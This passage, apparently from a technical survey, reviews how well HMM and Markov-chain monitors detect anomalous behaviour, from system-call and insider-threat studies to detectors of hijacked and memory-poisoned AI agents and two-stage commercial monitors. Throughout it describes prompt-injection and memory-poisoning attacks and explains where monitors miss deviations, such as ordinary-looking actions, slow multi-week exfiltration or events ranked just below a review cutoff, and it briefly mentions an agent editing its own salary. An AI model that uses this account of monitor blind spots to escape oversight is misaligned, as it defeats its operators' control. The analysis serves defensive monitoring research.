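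These rates look small because they are shares of individual calls or short sequences. The ordinary test data for sendmail contained 35.6 million calls in 57,775 traces. A monitor that wrongly flagged one call in 10,000 would raise about 3,600 flags, which could affect up to 6% of the traces. Warrender and colleagues estimate that a rate of one in 1,000 is roughly the same as flagging every trace. They also acknowledge that their way of counting favours the HMMs. One misplaced call appears in several overlapping sequences, so it can give stide several mismatches, but it usually gives an HMM only one.

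T-stide consistently did worse than the other methods, which shows the risk of treating rare behaviour as suspicious. A few sequences made up so much of the data that many other ordinary sequences looked rare beside them. An HMM is less crude because the probability it gives each call depends on the calls before it, but common behaviour can distort an HMM too. Print jobs differ mainly in how many times the program reads and writes, which depends on the length of the document. Baum-Welch used most of the states to model this variation, and the resulting HMMs were less likely to detect the attack. Accuracy improved when the researchers gave the HMM a ready-made loop of one reading state and one writing state before fitting it.

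An HMM can also accept harmless sequences that it has never seen. If a program's ordinary traces contain the same call once, three times or four times in a row, but never twice, an HMM will probably accept it twice in a row, while stide will report at least some mismatches. In the data Warrender and colleagues studied, sequences of this kind were always harmless.

### Combining an HMM with a database

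Hoang, Hu and Bertok designed a detector that uses a database of normal sequences and an HMM. Its second test compares the probability the HMM assigns to a short sequence with a fixed threshold. Hoang and Nguyen compared this two-layer detector with the database alone and with a new version based on fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth instead of yes or no. The fuzzy version uses 17 handwritten rules to combine the HMM's probability for a sequence, the sequence's distance from the known normal sequences and its frequency in the ordinary data.

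They used sendmail traces that the New Mexico group had generated artificially, with one million calls for training and 150,000 for measuring false alarms. The database alone wrongly flagged 0.147% of 11-call sequences (about 220), the two-layer detector 0.107% (about 160) and the fuzzy version 0.077% (about 115). Adding the HMM to the database therefore removed about a quarter of the false alarms. More training data of the same kind would probably not have removed many more, because doubling it from 500,000 to one million calls reduced the two-layer detector's rate only from 0.115% to 0.107%.

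The detection results use a different unit, a region of 20 sequences. Hoang and Nguyen divided six attack traces into these regions and treated a region as abnormal if more than 40% of its sequences were flagged. The two-layer detector found between 12% and 38% of the regions in each trace abnormal, and the fuzzy version found between 60% and 77%. On this basis, they report that the fuzzy version detected all the attacks. But they do not report how many ordinary regions would exceed the same 40% limit, so readers cannot work out how many false alarms a reviewer would see. They also say they chose the fuzzy sets empirically, but not whether they used the test data to do so.

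A more basic problem is that many system-call studies ignored false alarms. Li and Das (2018), in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, point out that most research on stide assumed that the training data contained all of a program's normal behaviour, which would leave no false alarms to measure. Warrender and colleagues and Hoang and Nguyen did better because they tested on ordinary traces they had kept out of training.

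### Commands typed by people

Lane collected the commands of eight Unix users over more than two years and fitted a separate HMM to each user. Lane treated each word of a command as a symbol but replaced file names with a count. This reduced the number of different symbols from over 35,000 to about 2,500 and greatly improved accuracy. Lane could not obtain records of real intruders, so the other seven users took their place. The test therefore measured whether an HMM could distinguish between users, none of whom was doing anything wrong.

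For each test, Lane fitted the HMM to 1,000 words, set the thresholds on the next 1,000 and measured false alarms on the following 3,000. The monitor calculated the likelihood of each window of 100 words. Lane used the two-sided test described earlier, with a lower threshold to flag unlikely windows and an upper one to flag windows that looked too typical, since an intruder might replay the owner's old commands. The target false-alarm rates ranged from 0.5% to 10%.

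In the example Lane discusses most closely, the actual false-alarm rates ranged from 8.3% to 18.3%. At the strictest setting, false alarms were about 17 times as common as intended. Lane attributes this to changes in the user's behaviour or tasks between the training period and the test. For example, users often changed their habits at the start of an academic semester.

The calibration data may also have been too small. A thousand words contain 901 overlapping windows of 100 words, but only ten that don't overlap. The conformal method needs at least 199 independent windows for a target of 0.5%, or about 20,000 words. Lane also fitted the HMM to only 1,000 words, although with 50 states and 2,500 symbols it has about 127,000 free parameters.

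Lane gives no overall detection rate, but describes detection as generally fair to good, depending heavily on which user played the intruder. For the user in the example, the average time to an alarm was nearly ten times longer on the owner's commands than on other people's, so the HMM had learned something about that person. For another user, who spent long sessions on one repetitive task, the threshold was so lenient that the monitor accepted nearly everyone. This user's training and calibration data may have covered different tasks, which would have made even ordinary commands score badly during calibration. In one test of a third user, the monitor caught most impostors but often rejected the owner as well.

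A 50-state HMM was much better than a one-state HMM at recognising impostors, but it accepted the real user only about 1% more often on average. Two-state HMMs were slightly better than 50-state ones at recognising impostors and slightly worse at accepting the real user. The best number of states varied between users. One state worked best for the user with the repetitive sessions, and 15 worked best for a user who typed complex commands.

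*Host-Based Intrusion Detection Using Dynamic and Static Behavioral Models* (Yeung and Ding, 2003) compares an HMM with a simpler model that counts how often each event occurs and ignores the order. The HMM did better on programs' system calls, but the simpler model did better on users' typed commands. Order may matter more in programs, which repeat fixed procedures, than in the work of people, who move between tasks.

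Their false-alarm rate was the share of ordinary traces that the monitor flagged, which is closer to a reviewer's workload than a rate per call. For the commands people typed, they set the threshold on separate ordinary data. For two of the four programs, they had too few ordinary traces to set any aside for choosing the threshold or testing. For a third, they tried separate threshold data but went back to the training data because the result was better. The results for programs are therefore less reliable than those for people.

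These studies are also not fully independent, because some of them share data. Yeung and Ding took their system calls from the New Mexico group's public archive and their typed commands from the eight users Lane had studied. Hoang and Nguyen also used the New Mexico archive. A quirk in either dataset could therefore affect the results of several papers.

### Simulated employees and weekly updates

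Rashid and colleagues used an HMM to look for insider threats, meaning harm by people with legitimate access to a system. They used part of the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, an artificial collection of computer logs. That part covers 18 months of activity by 1,000 employees, 70 of whom carry out one of three kinds of attack. The dataset's creators call the amount of malicious activity unrealistically high. Rashid and colleagues reply that this should not affect their results, because they model each employee separately. That is reasonable for the detection and false-alarm rates, but precision would be lower in a company with fewer malicious insiders.

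They divided each employee's activity into weeks and used either 7 symbols, such as "email" and "website", or 16 more specific ones that recorded details such as whether a login was at the weekend. The more specific symbols made little difference, perhaps because artificial employees lack the variety of real ones. They based the anomaly score on the log-probability of the whole week without dividing by the number of actions, so busy weeks tended to look more suspicious.

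The HMM changed over time. It began with an employee's first five weeks, which Rashid and colleagues assumed to be free of attacks. Each later week, the program scored the new activity and then trained the HMM on it. A setting called inertia controlled how much of the old model remained. If λ is the inertia, the update has this form:

new probabilities = λ · (old probabilities) + (1 − λ) · (probabilities fitted to the new week)

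With ten states, the AUROC was 0.535 at an inertia of 0.9, only slightly better than chance. It rose to 0.776 at 0.5 and reached its highest value, 0.830, at 0.05. The best version therefore relied almost entirely on the latest week, which surprised Rashid and colleagues. One possible explanation is that the simulated employees changed little from week to week until they attacked, which would make the latest week an unusually good guide to their normal behaviour. With real employees, such a model could raise a false alarm when someone returns from holiday.

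Rapid updating also means that the HMM soon learns to treat a deviation as normal, so the monitor has only one good chance to catch an attack that lasts several weeks. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss someone who took sensitive files steadily over several months.

Rashid and colleagues report a detection rate of 85% at a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the false-alarm rate is a share of weekly records, monitoring 1,000 employees would produce about 200 false alarms a week. Over the roughly 73 weeks after the initial training, that is about 14,600 false alarms for about 60 detected insiders. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the inertia after seeing which value gave the best results on the test data, and the 85% comes from a curve that covers every possible threshold. A real company could not tune the monitor in this way, because it would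 not know who the insiders were.

In one case that the HMM detected, an employee began to log in after hours, used a removable drive and uploaded data to WikiLeaks. The seven simple symbols did not distinguish a visit to WikiLeaks from a visit to any other website, or a login at midnight from one at noon. The week still stood out sharply because this employee had not normally used removable drives or copied files to them. An employee who used such drives every day could have carried out the same theft without producing any unusual symbols.

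### Detectors that replaced HMMs

Later researchers tried other models to capture patterns over longer stretches of activity. Some trained neural language models on system calls, treating each call as a word. Rashid and colleagues suggested replacing their HMM with a long short-term memory network, a type of recurrent neural network. An HMM needs about 2ᵏ states to remember k yes-or-no facts about the past, or about 1,000 states for ten facts. A neural network can store the same facts more efficiently, but may need much more training data.

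Creech and Hu (2014) instead looked for patterns of system calls that need not be consecutive, hoping to detect more attacks with fewer false alarms. Writing 15 years after the study by Warrender and colleagues, they described the false-alarm rate of this kind of detector as "notoriously high".

Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data*, still named false alarms as the main weakness of anomaly detection. They reported from their work with several security teams that detection in practice relied mostly on rules and signatures of known attacks, along with people reading logs. Rules miss new attacks but raise relatively few false alarms. Newer models had not made anomaly detection the usual choice, though they may have improved on HMMs in particular tests.

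### From programs and people to AI agents

Operators of AI agents, like these researchers, have sequences of actions, many ordinary records and few confirmed deviations. Operators also need to know how many alerts a monitor raises per session or per day, but most of these studies do not report this.

The system-call results probably overstate how well an HMM would detect an agent's deviations. A program such as sendmail repeats the same code, so its behaviour is fairly regular, and many attacks make it do things it would not otherwise do. An agent can receive a new kind of task at any time, and it can deviate with the same tools it uses for legitimate work. The harmful part may be in a tool call's arguments, and these HMMs did not take arguments as input.

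Lane's users are a closer comparison to AI agents because they also choose their own actions and change tasks. But an operator who copied Lane's method would test a monitor on traces from a different AI model. This test would be easy to arrange, and the monitor might do well because models differ in their ordinary habits. However, it would have learned to recognise a model, and might still miss a deviation by the agent it was meant to monitor. It could also raise many false alarms after a harmless update. Lane's HMMs became inaccurate within a few thousand words even though each user was still the same person, and an operator may replace the model behind an agent several times a year.

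Two of the older practices would be useful for agents. Yeung and Ding's comparison with a simple count of events would show whether the hidden states improve detection. Warrender and colleagues decided how much training data to collect by adding traces until, on average, fewer than one new six-call sequence appeared per ten traces. An operator could do the same with an agent's symbols. If new sequences kept appearing at a steady rate after thousands of ordinary sessions, the training data would still be missing much of the agent's normal behaviour, and a monitor that flagged unfamiliar sequences would keep raising false alarms.

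## Experiments with sequence detectors on AI agents

Researchers have tested many detectors on AI agents' traces, but apparently not an HMM fitted to ordinary sessions. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues came closest in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), where they fitted HMMs to agents' traces, but only to compare the HMMs' size with that of other models. Looking for departures from normal or expected behaviour is common enough to have its own category in the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026).

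An HMM monitor can be fitted to ordinary sessions alone, and it scores each session by how improbable it is. Each detector below has at most one of these properties. In *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, Dang (2026) built an automaton from verified benign tool calls, but the automaton only allows or blocks each call and doesn't score it. Cho and colleagues scored improbability, but they fitted their models to both failed and successful runs.

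The other studies have neither property. Dhodapkar and Pishori (*SAFETYDRIFT*, 2026) and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (*ProbGuard*, 2026) fitted Markov chains to traces that included violations, and used the chains to estimate the chance of a future violation. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, 2026) and Leong (*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, 2026) trained classifiers on labelled attacks.

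### How predictable agents are

Cho and colleagues used twelve public datasets from agents doing tasks such as writing code, browsing the web and serving customers. They reduced each message to one symbol from a set of 6 to 42, depending on the dataset, and gave their model one state for each symbol plus a starting state. The state is the latest symbol, so the model is a plain Markov chain. Its basic score is the average surprise per step, as in an HMM monitor, but measured in bits, each equal to 0.69 of the units used so far.

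Averaged over five of the datasets, surprise was 2.44 bits per step for a model that ignored the order of actions, 0.93 for the Markov chain, and 0.73 for the best model with a longer memory. Most of what can be predicted about these agents' next action can therefore be predicted from the previous action alone. An HMM with the same symbols would probably improve on the chain by no more than about 0.2 bits per step.

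This regularity did not make failures easy to spot. On the eight labelled datasets of real traces, Cho and colleagues found that the chain's permitted transitions ruled out every randomly generated sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled real ones. But the share of each real session that the permitted transitions covered separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50). One reason is that they had fitted the chain to failed runs too, so it permitted the transitions that occur in failures. Even so, a monitor that catches nearly every random or shuffled sequence may be useless for detecting real failures.

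Surprise was more useful when combined with other information. A classifier trained on labelled successes and failures had an AUROC of 0.799 on coding runs, 0.894 on a safety benchmark called ATBench and 0.941 on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company. The classifier used message lengths, error rates and timing as well as five measures of surprise, so these results don't show how well surprise would do alone. When Cho and colleagues based the surprise measures on the last two symbols instead of one, the mean AUROC fell by 0.021.

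They also give a formula for how many sessions it takes to observe every ordinary transition at least once. If there are r transitions and each appears in at least a share p of independent sessions, the chance of missing any of them is at most δ after N sessions, where:

N = (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

For the coding data, with 51 transitions, p at 1% and δ at 5%, N is 693. If the rarest transitions appeared in only one session in a thousand, p would be 0.1% and N about 6,900. An HMM fitted to fewer than N sessions could raise false alarms on ordinary transitions that were absent from those sessions.

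The set of permitted transitions seems to depend more on the agent's tools and tasks than on the language model. A chain fitted to customer-service traces from four models covered every step that each model took, but this is weak evidence because the fitting data included all four models. Failure detection transferred less well between models, with the classifiers averaging an AUROC of 0.877 on the model that supplied their training runs and 0.786 on the others. This fits the earlier finding that models with the same harness tend to behave differently.

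### Test sets full of failures and attacks

Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that works during a run. Its two rules concern how often the agent goes round in cycles and how many different states it has visited. On coding runs, the monitor had an F1 of 0.904 and raised its alerts, on average, after 32% of the run. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and its maximum is 1.

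However, 84.3% of the runs failed, and Cho and colleagues point out that a monitor that flagged every run would have had an F1 of 0.914. Their monitor's precision was 85.9%, only 1.02 times the share of runs that failed. This ratio, the lift, would be 1 for a monitor that flagged runs at random. Their monitor detected 95.5% of failures, but these figures imply that it also flagged about 84% of successful runs.

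Test sets with many bad sessions are common in this field. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent monitors, including those of *TraceAegis*, *TrajAD* and *Trajectory Guard*. In test sets that contained both normal and bad sessions, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Six of the eleven did not test on a second benchmark or data source. Only Dang's evaluation tested whether an attacker who understands the detector can evade it. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some work.

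A detector can score well on a balanced test set and still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Zavrak notes that *TraceAegis* reported an F1 above 0.94 on a test set in which about half the sessions were anomalous. If its precision and detection rate were both 94%, its false-alarm rate would be 6%. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision would then fall to 24%. Zavrak also cites a classifier with a much higher false-alarm rate, which was trained on about 35,000 synthetic traces and flagged 66.7% of benign data.

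Abbasi and colleagues ran their own tests on hijacked agents, which follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. They used two benchmarks:

- AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic sessions in five domains, such as email, banking and medicine. A language model wrote them. They comprise 5,536 hijacked sessions, 4,000 ordinary ones, 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks.
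- AgentDojo contains recorded runs of real language models in simulated workplaces, banks and travel services. The main test used 2,294 sessions in which an attack succeeded and 392 with no attack.

The experiments used several detectors trained on AgentDrift, with each threshold set to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. The simplest detector used ten features of a session, such as its length and the number of different tools. A second added the number of times the agent called each tool. A third, the closest to an HMM, was a recurrent network that processed the sequence of tools along with the ten features. A fourth used the frequencies of words in the full text.

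For comparison, the experiments included AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It needs no training on either benchmark. It was run with Llama 3.3 and with Claude Sonnet 5.5, using its own decision rule instead of a fitted threshold.

The first four columns of figures in the table come from AgentDrift, and precision is calculated assuming that 2% of sessions contain attacks. The last column shows the AUROC of the same detectors on AgentDojo.

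| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5% | 0.482 |
| Ten features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% | 0.473 |
| Ten features and tool sequence | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 0.513 |
| Words in full text | 0.999 | 76% | under 0.4% | over 77% | 0.520 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7% | 0.930 |
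| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5% | 0.934 |

The detector with tool counts has an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of only 7.6%. It would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, about 188 of them false, while the sequence detector would raise 58, about 44 of them false. In the earlier example of 10 deviations among 10,000 sessions, the sequence detector would catch about 7 and raise about 450 false alarms, a precision of 1.5%. An HMM would probably be worse at detecting these attacks, because the network was trained on thousands of them.

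Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The detector with tool counts flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of hard negatives. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. The figures in the table are for a mix in which 27% of harmless sessions are hard negatives, as in the test data. An operator whose agents routinely make payments or share files might have a higher share of hard negatives.

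### Unfamiliar tools

An agent's tools change over time, so Abbasi and colleagues tested how well a detector handles tools absent from its training data. They hid a random share of AgentDrift's 103 tool names in the test sessions and changed nothing else. Hiding every name raised the sequence detector's false-alarm rate from 4.5% to 73.7% and lowered its AUROC from 0.936 to 0.674.

The ten-feature detector never used tool names, so its AUROC stayed at 0.830. With about half the tool calls hidden, the detector with tool counts no longer outperformed it. An operator who compares the two on familiar tools could therefore choose the one that will do worse after a few months of changes to the tools.

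The sequence detector failed because no training session contained an unknown tool. The detector represents each tool as a list of numbers that it learns from examples, with a spare list for unknown tools. Without examples of unknown tools, training never gave the spare list useful values, so harmless sessions scored higher when unknown tools appeared in them.

To remedy this, Abbasi and colleagues applied dropout to the tool inputs. During training, they replaced each tool name with the "unknown" symbol 20% of the time, so the network learned to work without some of the names. The false-alarm rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid. Hiding names still lowered the AUROC, from 0.943 to 0.794, because the names carry information. Dropout did not worsen the detector's performance on familiar tools.

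The same method should work for an HMM. In the earlier smoothing example, an event absent from the fitting sessions had a surprise of 6.9. If the operator replaced a fifth of the symbols in those sessions with "unknown", that symbol would have a probability of about 0.2 in every state and a surprise of only 1.6. A harmless new tool would then cause far fewer false alarms, but the HMM would also lose most of its ability to detect deviations that consist of using an unfamiliar tool.

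Dropout does not solve every problem with thresholds. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a detector that converts the text of each step into a list of numbers, so a new tool's name is not an untrained input. When they trained it on four domains and tested it on the fifth, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6% in three of the five cases. In the other two, its detection rate fell to 35% and 62%.

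Resetting thresholds with 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain lowered the false-alarm rate of the detector with tool counts from at least 50% to between 22% and 31%. It also lowered the sequence detector's detection rate to between 12% and 27% when 2% of sessions contained attacks. Recalibration can bring the number of alerts back to a target, but it can't make a detector rank sessions correctly.

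### A second benchmark

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. At its original threshold, the detector with tool counts flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The same kinds of detector could detect AgentDojo attacks when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, with AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996.

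The benchmarks differ in many ways, and the experiment can't show which difference matters most. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift. The detectors had probably also learned quirks of the data. In AgentDrift's training data, "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless ones, so searching for those phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998. The full-text detector's AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise a hijacked agent.

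AlignmentCheck did well on AgentDojo, perhaps because it checks whether an action serves the user's request. However, Meta had already evaluated the prompt on this benchmark, so the result may overstate its performance. AlignmentCheck would still raise many false alarms. With Llama 3.3 it flagged 17.3% of harmless AgentDojo sessions, which gives a precision of 9.6% when attacks make up 2% of sessions. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 it flagged only 3.8%, which gives a precision of 32% at the same attack rate (95% interval 20% to 59%). The Claude version flagged 31% of harmless sessions on AgentDrift.

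An HMM needs no examples of attacks, so an operator can fit it to sessions from the agent it will monitor instead of using a detector trained on a benchmark. That removes one cause of poor transfer, but the operator would still not know how many real attacks the HMM would catch.

### Estimating the risk of a violation

A Markov chain can estimate where a session is heading as well as how unusual it has been. Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor, SafetyDrift, that tracks the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. Fixed rules convert these facts into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, reading sensitive data raises a session to "mild", and an irreversible network action after that raises it to "violated", a level that no session can leave.

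The chain's transition probabilities come from 285 sessions in which Claude Sonnet worked in a simulated environment. An agent in the "mild" state has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying in "mild" and a 13% chance of moving to "elevated". In "elevated", the chance of a violation is 7% per step. The probability that an agent in "mild" commits a violation within two steps is therefore 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%. Within five steps it is 46%. The monitor raises an alert when this probability exceeds a threshold.

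In a test on 72 sessions, SafetyDrift detected 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and flagged 4 of 34 safe sessions (11.8%). It gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. A language model that judged one step at a time detected 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe sessions. Because the test was small, the 95% interval for SafetyDrift's false-alarm rate runs from 5% to 27%.

The type of task may explain the whole result. In the full data, violations occurred in all the research and communication sessions and 80% of the data-handling sessions, but in only 3% to 4% of the coding and system-administration sessions. Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain to each type, and the monitor is given each session's type. Their test set had the same mix of task types and violations as the full data, so it would have contained about 36 violating and 4 safe sessions of the two risky types. A rule that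 flagged every session of those types, regardless of the agent's actions, would also have detected 94.7% of violations at a false-alarm rate of 11.8%.

Another result fits this explanation. A chain that used the last two risk levels predicted the next level correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the original chain, but both had the same detection and false-alarm rates. The chain may still help with the timing of an alert, but the detection figures are no evidence that the sequence of actions adds any information beyond the task label.

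The definition of a violation is also crude. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their labels depend on which tools the agent used, not on what it sent. If an agent read customer records and then emailed a summary with all personal details removed, the session could count as a violation.

Wang and colleagues' monitor, ProbGuard, estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. Each state is a combination of yes-or-no conditions chosen by an expert. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. Wang and colleagues built the Markov chain for each scenario from only 30 traces, although the paper's formal guarantee for this kind of prediction would need between 185 and 1,016.

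The false-alarm rates come from a test on self-driving software, not a language model. With the threshold at 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and predicted the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios. It gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning, but only 0.01 seconds in one scenario. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 0.7, the warning in that scenario increased to about 15 seconds, but every safe drive caused a false alarm.

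A second test used a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard halted the agent at a strict threshold of 0.9, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard instead warned the agent and let it reconsider, it behaved unsafely in 14.1% of cases and completed 47.7% of its tasks. An operator can tolerate more false alarms if each one only causes the agent to reconsider, but a warning is a poor safeguard against an agent that intends to misbehave.

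### Blocking unfamiliar sequences

Dang designed a firewall for agents that follow structured workflows. It compiles verified benign tool calls into an automaton that defines which tools may follow which, in what context and with what parameters. The firewall checks each call before it runs and blocks anything outside these limits.

In tests of the firewall on the Agent Security Bench, attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time on average across five scenarios. In the three scenarios with structured workflows, the rate was 2.2%, compared with 12.8% for a scanner that examined each call without its history. No multi-step attack succeeded in the structured workflows. The firewall caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail. At 10,000 ordinary sessions a day, that would be about 200 failed tasks, each more disruptive to a user than a false alert is to a reviewer.

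Dang also spliced together 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. Only 14 followed a path that the automaton permitted, and the limits on parameters stopped all 14. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share that would pass those limits reaches as high as 23%. Dang concludes that the last line of defence is an exact list of allowed values for sensitive parameters.

The low success rate of spliced attacks may not carry over to an agent's own deviations. Cho and colleagues' chain also ruled out nearly all shuffled traces, but its permitted transitions could not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. According to Abbasi and colleagues' audit, the benign traces in Dang's evaluation came from one benchmark and the attacks from another. Differences between the benchmarks may have made the attacks easier to recognise.

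### A misleading comparison group

Leong withdrew a recommendation to use a detector for memory poisoning after testing it on ordinary sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to store a malicious instruction that the agent follows in a later session, for example by emailing a document to the attacker. If the agent has to call a tool to look up the attacker's address in its memory, that call must come before the email. Leong found no exception in 289 successful attacks. If the software instead inserts memories into the prompt without a tool call, the retrieval does not appear in the log of tool calls.

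The detector uses only the number and order of tool calls. In the original evaluation, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) had an AUROC of 0.99. A single rule that checked whether the agent had retrieved a memory before sending an email had an AUROC of 0.956.

However, all 2,520 sessions in that evaluation contained an attack. The attack succeeded in 1,919 of them, and in the other 601 a defence blocked it or the agent refused to carry it out. The detector therefore only had to separate successful attacks from failed ones, and a retrieval followed by an email was a good sign that an attack had succeeded. But an agent also produces this sequence when a user asks it to send a report to an address in its memory.

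Leong tested the detector on 4,160 harmless sessions, across 13 models, in which agents used their memories to send emails. The false-alarm rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%, but it was 100% among the sessions in which the agent retrieved a memory before sending. If 1% of sessions contained an attack, at most 3.85% of the alerts would point to real attacks.

Checking the recipient did not solve the problem. In a test, a rule that flagged emails to outside addresses flagged all 129 legitimate business emails, and combining the rule with the detector still flagged 45%. Leong also found that the original data contained only 22 distinct combinations of feature values. A lookup table of those combinations matched the random forest's AUROC, and on combinations held out of training, accuracy was no better than always guessing the more common class.

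An HMM fitted to ordinary sessions might not raise these false alarms. If the agent often retrieved a memory and then sent an email in the fitting data, the HMM would give that sequence a normal score. But it would then also miss the attack, because the symbols are the same whether the address belongs to a colleague or to the attacker.

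## What deployed monitoring and real incidents show

Google and Datadog, a company that sells software for monitoring computer systems, both use a low-compute statistical model to choose which records a language model should read. A hidden Markov model could do this too. Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026 give some idea of what it would have to detect.

### Google's and Datadog's detectors

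Google's Agent Anomaly Detection monitors agents that customers run on Google's cloud. In September 2026 it was in private preview, so customers had to apply to use it. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, a lightweight statistical check looks for outliers in all traffic, then a language model reads the flagged sessions and explains its verdicts. A further analysis can examine individual tool calls and their parameters. Customers must record the contents of prompts and responses, although the OpenTelemetry standard makes recording them optional.

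Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example in which a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its inventory tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The session contains no errors or explicit policy violations, but the statistical pass flags it because of the number and repetition of the calls. The language model then classifies the exchange as systematic scraping. The customer receives a "Resource exhaustion" finding with Critical severity and a probability of 95%, and advice such as limiting how often the user can call the tool.

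An HMM could easily miss this session, just as the two-state model missed the agent that kept reading the same file. A simple count of calls would work better. The session also may not be a deviation at all, since a warehouse manager doing a stocktake might make the same request and be entitled to see the catalogue. If the 95% figure is accurate, about one in 20 findings with that probability is wrong, but neither account describes checking it against confirmed cases.

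The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it can't stop the request it is analysing, but customers can use its findings to block later tool calls. Google also runs a detector for known signs of an attack, such as connections to malicious addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

Datadog is testing a similar design with a small group of customers. Its statistical model, Mambark, is closer to an HMM. Grislain, a Datadog scientist, describes it as a small language model with about 97 million parameters that learns to predict the next event in a security log. An event's anomaly score is its negative log-likelihood, as for a step in an HMM, but Mambark can use tens of thousands of earlier events to compute it. Each day it scores about 10 billion events and passes the 10,000 or so most surprising to an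 AI agent to investigate.

This is the vendor's own account, and its benchmarks use system, network and user logs, not AI agents' traces. Mambark had an F1 of at least 0.999 on two sets of supercomputer logs. On the CERT data about simulated insiders, which Rashid and colleagues also used, its AUROC was 0.879, below the best published result of 0.910. Grislain mentions a short round of extra training for each data source, so these results may not show how well likelihood works alone.

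The post's cost figures also seem inconsistent. It reports that the AI agent's investigations cost tens of dollars a day, which is at most about a cent for each of 10,000 multistep investigations. It estimates that running a leading language model on every event could cost tens of millions of dollars a day. The two-stage design would then be about a million times cheaper, but the post gives a factor of roughly ten thousand.

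### How a second stage changes the arithmetic

If a reviewer sees only the alerts that pass both stages, the combined rates are:

detection rate = D₁ × D₂

false-alarm rate = F₁ × F₂

D₁ and F₁ are the rates for the statistical model. D₂ and F₂ are the shares of its true and false alerts that the language model keeps. If the language model keeps one false alert in 20, the statistical model can raise 20 times as many false alerts without adding to the reviewer's workload.

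The next table uses the earlier example of 10,000 sessions with 10 deviations, where scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a deviation raises the score by 0.30. It assumes the language model keeps 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones.

| Design | Sessions the language model reads | Deviations that reach the reviewer | False alerts that reach the reviewer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
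| Statistical model alone, F₁ = 0.1% | 0 | 4.6 | 10 | 32% |
| Statistical model alone, F₁ = 1% | 0 | 7.5 | 100 | 7% |
| Both stages, F₁ = 2% | 208 | 7.5 | 10 | 43% |
| Both stages, F₁ = 10% | 1,009 | 8.6 | 50 | 15% |

With both stages and F₁ at 2%, the reviewer sees as many deviations as with the statistical model alone at 1%, but only a tenth of the false alerts. The benefit depends on how many false alerts the language model removes. AlignmentCheck, the language-model monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, flagged between 3.8% and 31% of harmless sessions when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the language model kept 31% of false alerts, the reviewer would see 62 of them instead of 10. The language model's error rate could be even higher in a two-stage system, because it would read only the harmless sessions that the statistical model had already flagged.

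The language model can't catch a deviation in a session that the statistical model didn't flag. With F₁ at 2%, even a perfect language model would catch only 8.3 of the 10 deviations. It would receive only about 2% of the deviations that produce ordinary symbols, such as the agent's edit to its own salary. At Datadog, a malicious event that ranked just below the day's 10,000 candidates would not reach the investigating agent.

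### Defining normal behaviour

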